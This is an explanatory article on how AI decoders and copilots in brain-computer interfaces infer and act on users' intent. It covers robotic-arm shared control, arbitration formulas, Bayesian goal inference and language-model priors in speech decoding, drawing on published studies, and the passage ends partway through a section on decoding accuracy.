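# Whose intent counts when an AI system decodes and acts on neural signals

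## What does a brain-computer interface read, and where does AI enter?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records neural activity and turns it into commands for a device such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Its main medical use is to help people who cannot move or speak because of paralysis. Engineers call a BCI-driven device a neuroprosthesis when it replaces a lost function such as reaching or speaking.

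Implanted BCIs spent more than two decades in small research trials, and a few are now leaving them. China's regulator approved an implant called NEO in March 2026. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) reports that in July a patient in Shanghai with an impaired hand received the first commercial implant of an approved invasive BCI. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, who used his BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. The evidence is still thin. Tu's (2026) safety review of implanted BCIs found that study groups are small and sometimes overlap. Many of the results below come from one or two people.

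Many BCIs now include AI that estimates what the user is trying to do and carries out part of it. This estimate, called the decoded intent, may differ from what the user wants.

In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016), Downey, Weiss and colleagues worked with a 28-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who controlled a robotic arm through implanted electrodes. They put two cubes on a table, 10 centimetres apart, and told him which one to lift. They did not tell the robot's software, so any reliable choice between the cubes had to come from him. He lifted the correct cube in 22 of 24 trials with help from a camera-guided system, and in 11 of 24 without it.

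### One reach, from electrode to arm

A brain-computer interface starts with electrodes, and their placement limits what the rest of the system can do. Scalp electrodes need no surgery but give a coarse signal. Electrodes on the brain's surface give a steadier signal, but each one sums the activity of many thousands of neurons, as *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains. Electrodes inside the cortex pick up the firing of single neurons or small groups, which allows finer control, but their signals drift within days.

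The man with the two cubes had electrodes inside his cortex. His surgeons placed them using anatomical landmarks, and they ended up in areas that handle touch and spatial information rather than in the motor cortex. This probably made his control worse, but control was still possible. A BCI doesn't have to record from a place in the brain where intentions are stored, because it needs only activity that varies reliably with what the user attempts.

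The next step, feature extraction, reduces the raw voltage to a few useful numbers. Software counted an event each time the voltage on a channel passed a threshold, a sign that one or more nearby neurons had fired. It tallied the events every 20 milliseconds and smoothed the tallies over a 440-millisecond window.

The decoder is the algorithm that maps these numbers to an estimated movement, word or choice. Engineers fit it to one person's brain. Downey and colleagues used a simple one, which starts from a model of how each channel responds to movement:

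f = b₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + b₃v₃ + b₄v₄

Here f is the square root of the channel's firing rate, v₁ to v₃ are the hand's velocities along three axes, v₄ is the velocity at which the hand opens or closes, and the b values come from training data. In use, the decoder inverts the model, computing the four velocities that best account for the firing rates of all channels at one moment. Those velocities are the command, which the robot's own software turns into joint torques. The arm moves, and the man sees where it goes and adjusts.

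*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of command: process control, in which the user steers the movement step by step, and goal selection, in which the user supplies only the destination ("the left cube") and the machine works out the rest. Goal selection is less tiring, but it leaves more of the action to software and tends to work only in well-defined settings with few options.

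Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, write the whole loop as a chain of random variables:

I → A → S → Î → I′

I is the user's intention, A is the neural activity that goes with it, S is the signal that the electrodes record, Î is the decoder's estimate of the intention, and I′ is the user's intention a moment later. With two cubes, I has two possible values. No device observes I directly. S usually has far fewer dimensions than A, so recording discards information. I′ depends on both I and Î. For example, a user who sees the arm veer right will then intend to correct it.

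### Active, reactive and passive systems

The two-cube task used an active BCI, in which the user deliberately produces the signal, often by attempting or imagining a movement. The link between the mental act and the command can be loose. Card and colleagues first told their participant to try to move his hand as if he were holding a computer mouse. He later reported that he had stopped thinking about moving and relied on "intuition", and the cursor still went where he wanted.

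In a reactive BCI, the brain responds to a stimulus. Lights might flash on each cube in turn while the user attends to one. About 300 milliseconds after the attended flash, the scalp recording shows a characteristic wave, the P300, and the system selects that cube. Steinert and colleagues object to the word "reactive" because the user is directing attention the whole time. That effort does not always produce a detectable signal. *Visual ERP-based brain–computer interface use* (2025) reports case studies of people with severe physical, speech and eye-movement impairments choosing among six targets. When they had to keep their gaze on the centre of the screen and shift only their attention, accuracy for three participants fell to about one in six, the level of guessing. Such a score doesn't show whether a person failed to attend or attended without producing a detectable response.

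Passive BCIs monitor a state, such as workload or surprise, without asking the user to do anything. They still matter to questions of intent because their output can steer a device. *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) used a passive BCI to guide a cursor toward one corner of a grid, without the participants knowing that they were influencing it. After each move, a classifier estimated from the scalp signal whether the move had matched the participant's expectations. When the classifier detected a match, the software made further moves in that direction more likely. On a six-by-six grid, the cursor reached the target in 23 moves on average, compared with 90 for random movement and 14 for a simulated cursor with perfect information.

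*Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* (2021) argues that only active and reactive systems let people change something intentionally. If that is right, no one intentionally moved Zander's cursor, even though it went to the right place.

### What decoders learn from

No instrument measures intention, so engineers train decoders on labels that stand in for it. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark et al., 2025) describes a typical session. Eight grey circles surround a ninth on a screen, and one of them turns green. The participant is told to attempt a movement as if pushing the cursor towards it. The software stores the neural activity from those seconds with a label that amounts to "wants to go to the green circle", even if the participant's mind wandered. Training then adjusts the decoder until its output matches the labels as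 closely as possible.

Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*, call the source of a decoder's training labels an "intention-oracle", a model of what the user must have intended given the task. One widely used method, ReFIT, takes the cursor movements a user produced and rotates each one to point at the target, on the assumption that the user was aiming there at every instant. The decoder then trains on the corrected movements. Merel and colleagues describe the quantity that training minimises as a surrogate, because the user's true intention is unavailable. Decoders trained this way control cursors much better than decoders trained on the uncorrected movements.

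Similar assumptions turn up throughout the field, and some are quite particular:

- Card and colleagues label each moment with the direction from cursor to target, and switch the label to zero once the cursor touches the target, because they assume that the user is then trying to hold still.
- In *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (2023), the examples of "rest" came from a participant who was talking and moving his hands and trunk. "Rest" there means "not trying to walk".
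- Downey and colleagues had the computer move the arm correctly while the man watched and attempted to control it. In a further round he steered, but the software removed any motion that did not lead straight towards or away from the target.

An accuracy figure from a cued task therefore measures agreement with the experimenter's instruction. In a laboratory this is usually a fair proxy for intent, since a cooperative participant who sees a green circle probably does try to reach it. Card and colleagues report that their speech decoder got 99.2% of words right when the participant attempted sentences from a screen. In free use at home, they had no cued sentence to compare against, so they asked him to rate each decoded sentence, and he marked 53.3% as fully correct without editing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of words and the second is a share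 of whole utterances, some of them very long, which he rated strictly. The home figure also depends on the participant's own judgment rather than a match with a given text, and nobody else can check it because only he knew what he had meant to say.

Neural signals drift, so a decoder becomes less accurate unless it is adjusted. Wilson and colleagues found that after one or two weeks an unadjusted decoder typically had a bias about 79% as large as the user's strongest push, which makes a cursor almost impossible to control. The standard remedy is another session of cued targets, during which the user cannot use the device for anything else. Their alternative infers from the cursor's path which target the user was probably heading for, then retrains the decoder on these guesses, giving more weight to the confident ones. It kept one participant in control for a month without a cued session.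 However, the label for what the user wanted is then inferred from movements the decoder produced. A confident mistake about the target could, in principle, train the decoder to repeat it, although in simulations this method held up better over time than one that realigned the neural signals.

### What the software adds

AI contributes to the final movement in three places, and the two-cube task had all of them.

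Some of the system's contribution comes from statistical assumptions built into the decoder. Merel and colleagues note that decoders assume by default that a device does not jump from place to place, which smooths its path. Downey's 440-millisecond smoothing has a comparable effect. If the man switches from the left cube to the right one halfway through, the command for the next fraction of a second still reflects his earlier attempt. Some such assumption is hard to avoid with signals this noisy, but it does not come from the user.

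A second contribution is a prior, which is what the system treats as likely before it has the neural evidence. Downey's system used a camera to match objects on the table against a library of models, each with suitable hand positions worked out in advance. The researchers defined a cone-shaped zone 25 centimetres long around each position. Once the robotic hand entered a cone, the software inferred that the man intended to grasp that object. This inference is sensible when someone steers the hand towards a cube, but it would be wrong if they wanted to push the cube aside, so Downey and colleagues suggest letting users switch the assistance off. In speech decoders, a language model supplies the prior by making some word sequences more likely than others.

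The computer's remaining contribution was to carry out parts of the movement automatically. It held the robot's wrist at a fixed angle throughout. Inside the cone, it kept the hand open and ignored the man's commands to close it until the hand was in position. He then had to give the closing command himself, after which the fingers gripped with a preset force and a filter screened out brief commands to let go. In shared control, the user's commands and the system's decisions jointly determine the action. The copilot is the AI component that infers the user's goal and helps to reach it. Arbitration, the rule that weights the user's command against the copilot's, is a separate design choice, both in this arm and in the newer scalp-based system that UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes.

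### Signal, command, action and want

Saying that the arm "did what he was thinking" combines four things that different people can check in different ways.

| | In the two-cube task | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural signal | Firing rates from the implanted electrodes | Anyone with the recording |
| Decoded command | Velocities for the hand and its grip | Anyone with the system's log |
| Executed action | The cube that the arm lifts | Anyone in the room |
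| What the user wanted | The cube he meant to lift | The user; the experimenters' instruction stands in for it |

A neural signal can differ from what the person wants even before any software processes it. In *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, Mehta (2025) argues that a BCI adds a step between intention and effect, because the user must imagine the movement. Someone deciding between two cubes may imagine reaching for both. If the decoder picks up a reach the person was only considering, the arm makes a movement that Mehta classes as voluntary but unintentional. Mehta makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often this happens. The argument also fits some users better than others, since a man who steers by "intuition" may not imagine the movement as a separate step.

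Drift causes a mismatch between the signal and the command. The neurons may respond to an attempted leftward reach in a new pattern, which last month's decoder turns into a movement somewhere else. The action differs from the command whenever the copilot overrides it, as when the man commanded the hand to close and it stayed open. That override helped him, since closing early would probably have knocked the cube away. Overriding a command can therefore bring the action closer to what the user wanted.

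In the two-cube task, the man failed 13 times without assistance, but never by lifting the wrong cube. In eight trials the arm pushed the right cube out of reach, and in five he ran out of time. With assistance he failed twice, once by moving the cube out of reach and once by lifting the wrong one. One wrong cube is far too little evidence to blame the copilot. The mistake could have come from the man's attention, the decoder or the cone around the other cube, and someone watching the arm could not have told which.

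## How is control of a movement shared between user and machine?

A robotic arm can follow only one velocity at a time. If the decoded command points towards a pill box and the copilot's plan leads to a mug, the arbitration rule has to turn the two into a single movement. Much of the theory behind such rules comes from experiments with people using joysticks. Brain signals are noisier than joystick signals, so a copilot has more to correct and more opportunity to replace the user's intended movement with its own prediction.

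### Handing over the movement

In a switching design, such as goal selection, control passes between user and machine at a definite moment. Sometimes the user triggers the handover. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) describes systems that start a pre-specified movement when they detect a particular mental state, such as an imagined movement or a response to a visual stimulus. In other systems, the software infers the goal from the user's steering and takes over once its confidence in that estimate passes a threshold. These designs complete tasks well, though users have often preferred to keep more control.

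A task can also contain many small handovers between user and machine. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* (Handelman, Osborn and colleagues, 2022), a 49-year-old man with six electrode arrays in his brain had to use two robotic arms, one holding a fork and the other a knife, to cut a piece of pastry and eat it. Positioning and orienting two robotic hands takes 12 values at every instant, but his decoder could supply four at most. In offline tests, it identified the attempted gesture 63.5% of the time for the left hand and 67.6% for the right, where guessing would give 20%.

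The researchers therefore divided the meal into steps. At each step the man controlled the few movements that mattered most, such as where the knife came down, and the software controlled the rest. The robot announced aloud which movements were his. He could choose what to eat and how large a piece to cut, but only within a region that kept the utensils in a safe and practical position. He cut and ate the pastry this way.

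The software still had to work out when he had finished a step. It smoothed his input to remove brief spikes, waited for him to start, and took a pause of more than 1.1 seconds to mean that he was satisfied. When the researchers set these values badly, steps ended before the fork or knife was where he wanted it. So although the user chooses the bite, this design still depends on a guess about what he wants, because a pause could also mean that he was hesitating or that the decoder had missed his gesture.

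### Blending two commands

Instead of taking turns, user and machine can both contribute at every instant. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the standard formula, a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_robot

Here u_user is the decoded command, u_robot is the command the copilot would give on its own, and a is the weight given to the copilot's command, between 0 and 1. Suppose the user commands 4 centimetres per second to the right and the copilot commands 4 to the left. With a at 0.25, the hand moves right at 2 centimetres per second. At 0.5 it stands still, and at 0.75 it moves left at 2 centimetres per second, against the user's command.

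The value of *a* usually rises with the software's confidence that it has identified the goal. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a general formulation of this approach, in which switching is the special case where *a* jumps from 0 to 1. The paper's user study indicated that no single setting suits everyone, and that *a* should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let users, some of them with spinal cord injuries, say in words how they wanted control divided.

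"Confidence" can mean something quite crude. In their experiments Dragan and Srinivasa computed it from distance alone:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 20 centimetres and the hand is 5 centimetres from the mug, confidence is 0.75. It is 0.75 even if the user is reaching past the mug for something behind it. Downey's cone-shaped zones relied on much the same assumption.

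Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, object to blending partly because the formula combines two decisions without checking the result. If the user steers left around a vase while the copilot steers right, each plan is safe, but their average hits the vase. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, address this problem by training the arbitration rule to give the human more authority where the robot has several options, such as two paths around an obstacle or two candidate objects.

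The other objection to blending is that help arrives late. Blending normally assists towards one predicted goal, so it does little until confidence in that prediction is high. In an experiment where people used a robot to spear food with a fork, Javdani and colleagues found that a blending system helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold.

### Inferring the goal

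Many systems estimate the goal with Bayes' rule. The software keeps a probability for each candidate. When new evidence comes in, it multiplies each probability by how likely that evidence would be if the candidate were the true goal, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two candidates it is easier to use odds:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood of the evidence if the goal is the pill box ÷ likelihood if it is the mug)

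Suppose a man wants his pill box, and the camera shows a mug and the pill box on the table. The copilot's prior is 80% for the mug and 20% for the pill box, so the odds for the pill box start at 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Each neural sample favours the pill box 2 to 1, which doubles the odds. After two samples the odds are 1, meaning the objects are equally likely, and after a third they are 2, making the pill box the more likely target.

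Meanwhile, the arm's movement depends on the arbitration rule. In the table below, both objects are ahead of the hand, with the mug to the left and the pill box to the right, and the decoder sends a full-speed command to the right throughout. The switching system takes over when one object's probability reaches 90%. The blending system sets a to the difference between the two probabilities.

| Samples counted | Odds for the pill box | Probability of the pill box | Switching at 90% | Sideways motion under blending |
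|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | Copilot waits | 0.2 of full speed, towards the mug |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Copilot waits | 0.33 of full speed, towards the pill box |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | Copilot waits | Full speed, towards the pill box |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | Copilot waits | Full speed, towards the pill box |
| 6 | 16 | 94% | Copilot fetches the pill box | Full speed, towards the pill box |

Under blending, the arm first moves the wrong way, even though the man is correctly commanding it to go right. The switching system avoids this error but provides no help until the sixth sample. If its threshold were 75% instead of 90%, it would have started moving the arm toward the mug before counting any neural evidence.

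A prior that favours the mug can still be reasonable. If the man takes the mug four times out of five, it speeds up most of his reaches, but it hinders him when he wants something less usual.

The example favors the software by multiplying the odds by 2 for each sample, which assumes that each one is new evidence. Downey's decoder smoothed its readings, so consecutive ones shared almost all of their data. Software that treated three such readings as independent would raise the odds far too quickly.

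A real system also needs a way to calculate the likelihoods. Javdani and colleagues assume that people choose roughly efficient commands, and write

p(u | x, g) = exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

Here x is the position of the hand and g is a candidate goal. Q is the cost of giving the command u now and then continuing sensibly to g, and V is the cost of the best route from x to g. If the user wants the pill box, a command that wastes little effort on the way there is likely, because its Q is close to V. A command that leads away from the box has a high Q and is unlikely.

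Only the user's commands should count as evidence in this calculation. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that some methods use only the hand's starting and current positions. If the copilot has pushed the hand towards the mug, such a method treats the push as evidence that the user wants the mug, and the copilot then pushes harder. Using the commands alone removes this loop, though perhaps not completely, because in the 2017 version a target's probability also rises when the user stays close to it, and the copilot may have moved the hand there.

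### Helping before the goal is known

Some movements are useful whatever the user wants. In the example both objects are ahead of the hand, so moving forward helps in either case. The method that Javdani and colleagues developed takes advantage of this by weighing every possible goal at once. For each action r that the robot could take, it computes an expected cost:

Q(r) = Σ p(g)·Q_g(x, u, r)

The expected cost of a robot action r is its cost for each goal g, multiplied by the probability of g and summed over all goals. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost. When it is far from any object, it moves towards all the candidates in proportion to their probabilities.

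In the example of the man reaching for his pill box, the robot pushes the hand forward from the start. Its sideways push begins at 0.6 of full strength towards the mug (0.8 minus 0.2), falls to 0.33 after one sample and to zero after two, then becomes 0.33 towards the pill box after three. The robot adds this push to the user's command rather than replacing part of it. If a full push and a full command move the hand at the same speed, the hand would head for the pill box from the beginning, slowly at first.

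The method is called hindsight optimisation because the software plans as if it will learn the user's true goal one step later. It makes this simplification because working out the best action while the goal stays hidden is too slow for real-time control. As a result, the software rates its plans too optimistically. The robot also never moves to find out what the user wants, because the plan assumes the goal will soon be known anyway. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because users supply commands all the time. The argument is weaker for a BCI user whose commands are mostly noise or who has stopped to think.

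In the first test, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending, and moved the joysticks less. But they felt less in control, and one complained that the robot seemed to have "a mind of its own". In the later feeding study, with 23 able-bodied people, hindsight optimisation got the intended bite onto the fork more often than either blending or unassisted control, and users preferred it.

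The feeding study also had a condition in which a fully autonomous robot chose the bite itself. Nobody told it which piece they wanted, so its success rate shows only that it could spear food.

### The UCLA copilots

In the designs above, engineers specify how the copilot should help, while a learned copilot learns this in training. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known learned copilot in BCI research, which comes from UCLA. The 2024 paper is a preprint, and the final version appeared in September 2025.

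The four participants were three people without impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. Each wore a cap with 64 electrodes. The decoder distinguished four actions. The paralysed participant attempted to move his left leg to steer the cursor left, his right leg to steer it right and both legs to steer it up, and he kept still to steer it down. Scalp recordings also pick up eye movements, and people tend to look where they want a cursor to go. To keep the decoder from relying on eye movements, the researchers trained it on trials in which the prompt "left leg" could appear anywhere on the screen.

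The cursor task had nine possible targets, eight in a ring and one in the centre. The copilot was a neural network that received the cursor's position and the velocity decoded from the user's brain signals, but not the signals themselves or which target the user had been prompted to reach. At each step it gave every target a "charge" between 0 and 1, and the charges pulled on the cursor much as electric charges would. The final velocity was 0.6 times the user's decoded velocity plus 0.3 times the copilot's. These weights were fixed, so the copilot had a greater effect when it was more confident only because it concentrated its charge on one target.

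Lee and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which software receives numerical rewards. The network received a reward when the cursor moved towards the correct target and a penalty when it moved away. Training took 1.2 million steps, too many for a human volunteer, so the researchers wrote a simulated user. The simulated user headed straight for one target, with a delay of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds when it changed direction and random errors in its aim. Its goal was always one of the nine targets and never changed once set.

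Real people then used the copilot. The paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with it, according to the published abstract quoted in Special Education Today. The preprint had reported 4.3 times as many for him and 2.3 times as many for the other participants.

Most of the improvement came at the end of the movement. The copilot made no statistically significant difference to how quickly the cursor first touched the target. After that, users took a median of 4.74 seconds to settle on the target without the copilot and 0.05 seconds with it. The copilot mainly kept the cursor from slipping off a target the user had already reached. In this task the user almost certainly wanted that, but on an ordinary screen a cursor also passes over buttons the user doesn't mean to press.

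A successful trial does not prove that the copilot inferred the right goal, because the user's own command also moved the cursor and could have outweighed a wrong guess. Lee and colleagues nevertheless state that the copilot inferred the right goal on every successful trial, because otherwise the cursor would not have reached it.

The robotic arm had a much simpler copilot, with no reinforcement learning. A camera and an object-recognition model located the blocks on a table and the crosses where they belonged. The participant steered the arm over the table. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of the centre of a block, it picked the block up, and when it came that close to a cross while holding a block, it put the block down. Without the copilot, participants had to keep the arm within a circle of 6 centimetres' radius for four seconds, after which it tried to grasp at the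 place where it had hovered.

Each trial named one block and one cross. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, as the final version is called, gives the counts:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
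| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The four participants' combined successes rose from 25 in 112 trials to 73. With four blocks and four crosses, an arm moving at random would get the right pair about one time in 16. The paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 trials, well above that rate, so his brain signals were clearly steering the outcome.

The copilot helped him by removing the need to hover for four seconds with a noisy signal and by correcting the grip so that the fingers closed on the centre of the block. It is less clear that the copilot was inferring his intent, as UCLA Samueli describes it. It didn't have to work out which block he wanted, because the arm took the first one it came close to.

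In a harder test, participants moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed man took a median of 392 seconds, and the others took 136. He left 93% of the blocks in the right place, even though he had failed 22 of 32 single-block trials with the same kind of help. He probably did better because he could now put a wrongly picked block back and try again, whereas a wrong pick in the single-block task counted as a failure. UCLA's statement that he could not do the arm task without AI seems to be based on the single-block trials, since Lee and colleagues report no unassisted attempts at the four-block task.

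### The wrong block

The paralysed participant completed seven of these longer sequences. In four of them, the researchers used a more complex rule for grasping. The arm had to be within 2.54 centimetres of a block, and that block had to score highest on a formula combining its distance from the arm with the angle between the direction to the block and the decoded direction of movement. The other trials used distance alone. In one sequence the arm picked up the wrong block, and twice it entered the zone around a cross without putting its block down. Lee and colleagues included these failures in their results.

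If anything, the incident suggests that closeness is a good guide to intent. The extra rule was meant to take account of the user's signal at the moment of grasping, but it seems to have made matters worse. A plausible reason is that the direction of movement at any instant depends on about a second of noisy recording, whereas the arm's position reflects everything the user has commanded over many seconds, so closeness averages over more evidence.

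The distance rule only works if people move towards the things they want and keep clear of the things they don't. The researchers arranged the table so that this was nearly true. They moved any block that landed within about 5 centimetres of another block or a cross, so two zones of 2.54 centimetres could hardly overlap. In a cutlery drawer, the zones would overlap constantly. Even on a tidy table, the direct route to a far block can pass over a near one, and the system would then pick up the near one. Javdani and colleagues' method instead reduces its help close to a likely target, so that the user can make the final adjustments.

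The researchers could tell it was the wrong block because they had prescribed the order. If the man had been choosing for himself, they would have logged a normal, successful pick.

### How much should the robot do?

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing control between user and robot. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each using a mobile robot to serve themselves a meal and a drink. With assisted teleoperation, users drove the robot by looking at direction controls, chose objects by looking at them, and used imagined movements to select one of two actions. With shared autonomy, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. With full automation, they used imagined movements to choose a drink and a meal from a menu, and the robot did everything else.

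Full automation required the least work, scored best for usability and was the general favourite. Agency scores differed slightly across the three levels overall, but no two levels differed significantly. Shared autonomy was about as reliable as full automation and let users decide what happened next, so Douglas and colleagues consider it the more promising design for open-ended use. They warn against reading the results as a general ranking, and the warning is justified because the levels differed in more than autonomy. After a failed grasp, for instance, the fully automatic robot kept trying by itself, while in assisted teleoperation the user had to select the object and the action again.

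Full automation also required the designers to specify in advance every meal and the sequence of actions for serving it. A user could not ask to inspect the pasta before deciding, or to have the wine moved out of the way.

The method for correcting errors shows how a restricted set of options can shape what the robot does. When the decoder picked the wrong one of two actions, the user could clench their jaw to cancel it, and the robot then automatically carried out the other. This saves time if the user is sure to want one of the two, but a user who clenches because they want the robot to do nothing gets the other action instead.

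### What the gains do not measure

In nearly all of these studies, as in the two-cube task, the experimenters assigned the participant's goal. That makes success easy to check, but a person with an assigned goal has little reason to hesitate or change their mind. Javdani and colleagues also assume in their mathematics that the goal stays fixed throughout. A copilot could do very well on such tests and still be hard to redirect when someone changes their mind halfway through a reach.

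Speed and success can also improve while the user is struggling against the machine. Javdani and colleagues examined the joystick movements of a participant who preferred blending. Under hindsight optimisation, this person sometimes pushed in the opposite direction to the robot, even when the researchers recalculated the robot's help using the correct goal. The two still disagreed about how to reach the object. The participant finished faster than with blending, so the timing data alone would not have shown the conflict.

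There is little evidence from the people these systems are meant to help. The studies by Javdani et al. and Douglas et al. used able-bodied volunteers. At UCLA, four people with spinal cord injuries tried the system. Two could not continue because the decoder did not distinguish their attempted leg movements well enough, and a third left for personal reasons, so the published results for paralysis come from one man. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls the UCLA work a preliminary proof of concept and notes that its tasks were not designed to simulate daily life.

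The most serious gap is that the user's goal may be missing from the software's list. Suppose the man at the table wants his glasses, which are just behind the pill box and which the camera has not recognised. His neural signals will favour the pill box over the mug, perhaps by the same 2 to 1, and after six samples the software will put the pill box at 94%. The calculation is correct, but the figure only means that the pill box is much more likely than the mug. Bayes' rule divides 100% among the objects on the list, so no amount of evidence can give the glasses any share of it.

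Designers could add a "none of these" option and have the copilot reduce its assistance when that option becomes likely. Lee and colleagues say that in a task with no fixed goals, such as free drawing, their system should behave like an ordinary BCI. The cursor copilot could in principle do this by setting all nine charges to zero, but the simulated user in its training always aimed for one of the nine targets, so the copilot was never rewarded for withholding assistance. Researchers could test this by asking participants on some trials to aim for an empty part of the screen, or to switch targets partway, and counting how often the copilot moves the cursor somewhere else.

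## How much of a decoded sentence comes from the user?

A copilot that helps with reaching can use a camera to list likely goals, but a camera can't show what a person might be about to say, so speech decoders rely on a language model instead. The language model corrects many misread sounds, but it can also replace a word the user tried to say with a more common one, and the resulting sentence reads just as smoothly.

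### From attempted speech to a synthetic voice

The man with ALS who used his BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours has 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. To use the speech decoder, he tries to talk. At first he made sounds when he tried, but he later switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less. The decoder works from attempted speech in both cases. Decoding private inner speech raises separate questions.

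In the system Card and colleagues describe, a neural network then converts the latest recordings, every 80 milliseconds, into probabilities for 41 possibilities: the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, silence, and a "blank" that adds no new sound. A search program looks through a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for those that fit the sounds. It extends many partial sentences at once and drops those whose scores fall too far behind, a method called beam search. Each score combines the fit to the neural data with a rating from an n-gram model, a simple language model that estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it. *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024) describes this two-stage design, sounds first and then words, as typical.

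The words appear on a screen while the man is still talking. When he finishes, the software reprocesses the whole sentence. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, a larger n-gram model lists the 100 most likely word sequences, and a large language model rescores them. With the later of the study's two decoders, this took a median of 1.8 seconds. From day 361 after surgery, the software also gave the large language model his recent sentences, so that it could favour candidates that suited the conversation. He can then choose to have the sentence read aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles his own before ALS.

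The vocabulary is a prior too. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2024 paper about the same man, reports 99.6% accuracy on his first day with the system, when it could output only 50 words. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2% even though the decoder had more training data. A 50-word decoder does well partly because it can't output any other word. If he had tried to say a word outside the vocabulary, the system could only have output words from it, much as the copilot chose the pill box when glasses weren't on its list.

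### How a fluent sentence can reverse the meaning

The search needs a rule for combining neural evidence with the language model. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, use a common one, which adds the two scores:

score(w) = log p_neural(w) + α · log p_language(w)

Here w is a candidate word or sentence, p_neural is its probability according to the neural data, p_language is its probability according to the context, and α is the weight on the language model. When α is zero, the context has no effect. For two candidates the rule is easier to follow as odds:

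final odds = neural odds × (language-model odds)^α

With α at 1, this is the same multiplication that updated the odds for the pill box.

Suppose the man tries to say "I can't come on Friday". "Can't" differs from "can" by one sound at the end, and the neural data favour "can't" by only 3 to 2. The language model, based on the rest of the conversation, favours "can" by 4 to 1. If the two sources are weighted equally, the odds for "can" are 2/3 × 4, or 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%, so the screen shows "I can come on Friday".

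| Weight α | Odds for "can" | Probability of "can" | Word on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% | can't |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 49% | can't |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 57% | can |
| 1 | 2.67 | 73% | can |
| 2 | 10.67 | 91% | can |

The neural data are identical in every row, but the output changes when α passes about 0.29. Engineers set α, typically by finding the weight that gives the fewest errors over many sentences, and that weight can still be wrong for this sentence.

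Repeating the sentence may not help, because the screen will show "can" again if the second attempt also gives 3-to-2 evidence and the software treats it as a new sentence. For a while, though, the user had no other way to correct an error. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) report that their first designs made him repeat the whole sentence whenever a word was wrong, which proved impractical. He could try to produce a clearer signal, because at equal weights the software would choose "can't" if the neural evidence favored it by more than 4 to 1. In prompted tests, Card and colleagues found that the decoder got more than 99% of words right when he voiced his attempts and 96.5% when he made them silently. But voicing tired him and slowed him from about 50 words per minute to about 31.

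Using the language model is still reasonable. If both sets of odds are right for this man, "can" is the correct output in 73% of such cases, so printing it causes fewer errors than printing "can't". But the errors come when he wants to say the less expected thing, which may be when the listener most needs to hear it.

### What a higher accuracy score leaves out

Zhang and Liu tested whether context helps a decoder, using recordings from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Volunteers listened to speech, and the decoder had to identify which of 1,464 audio segments they were hearing. It was right 44.4% of the time using the neural data alone, and 58.8% of the time when it also used evidence from the preceding moments to judge which sentence was playing.

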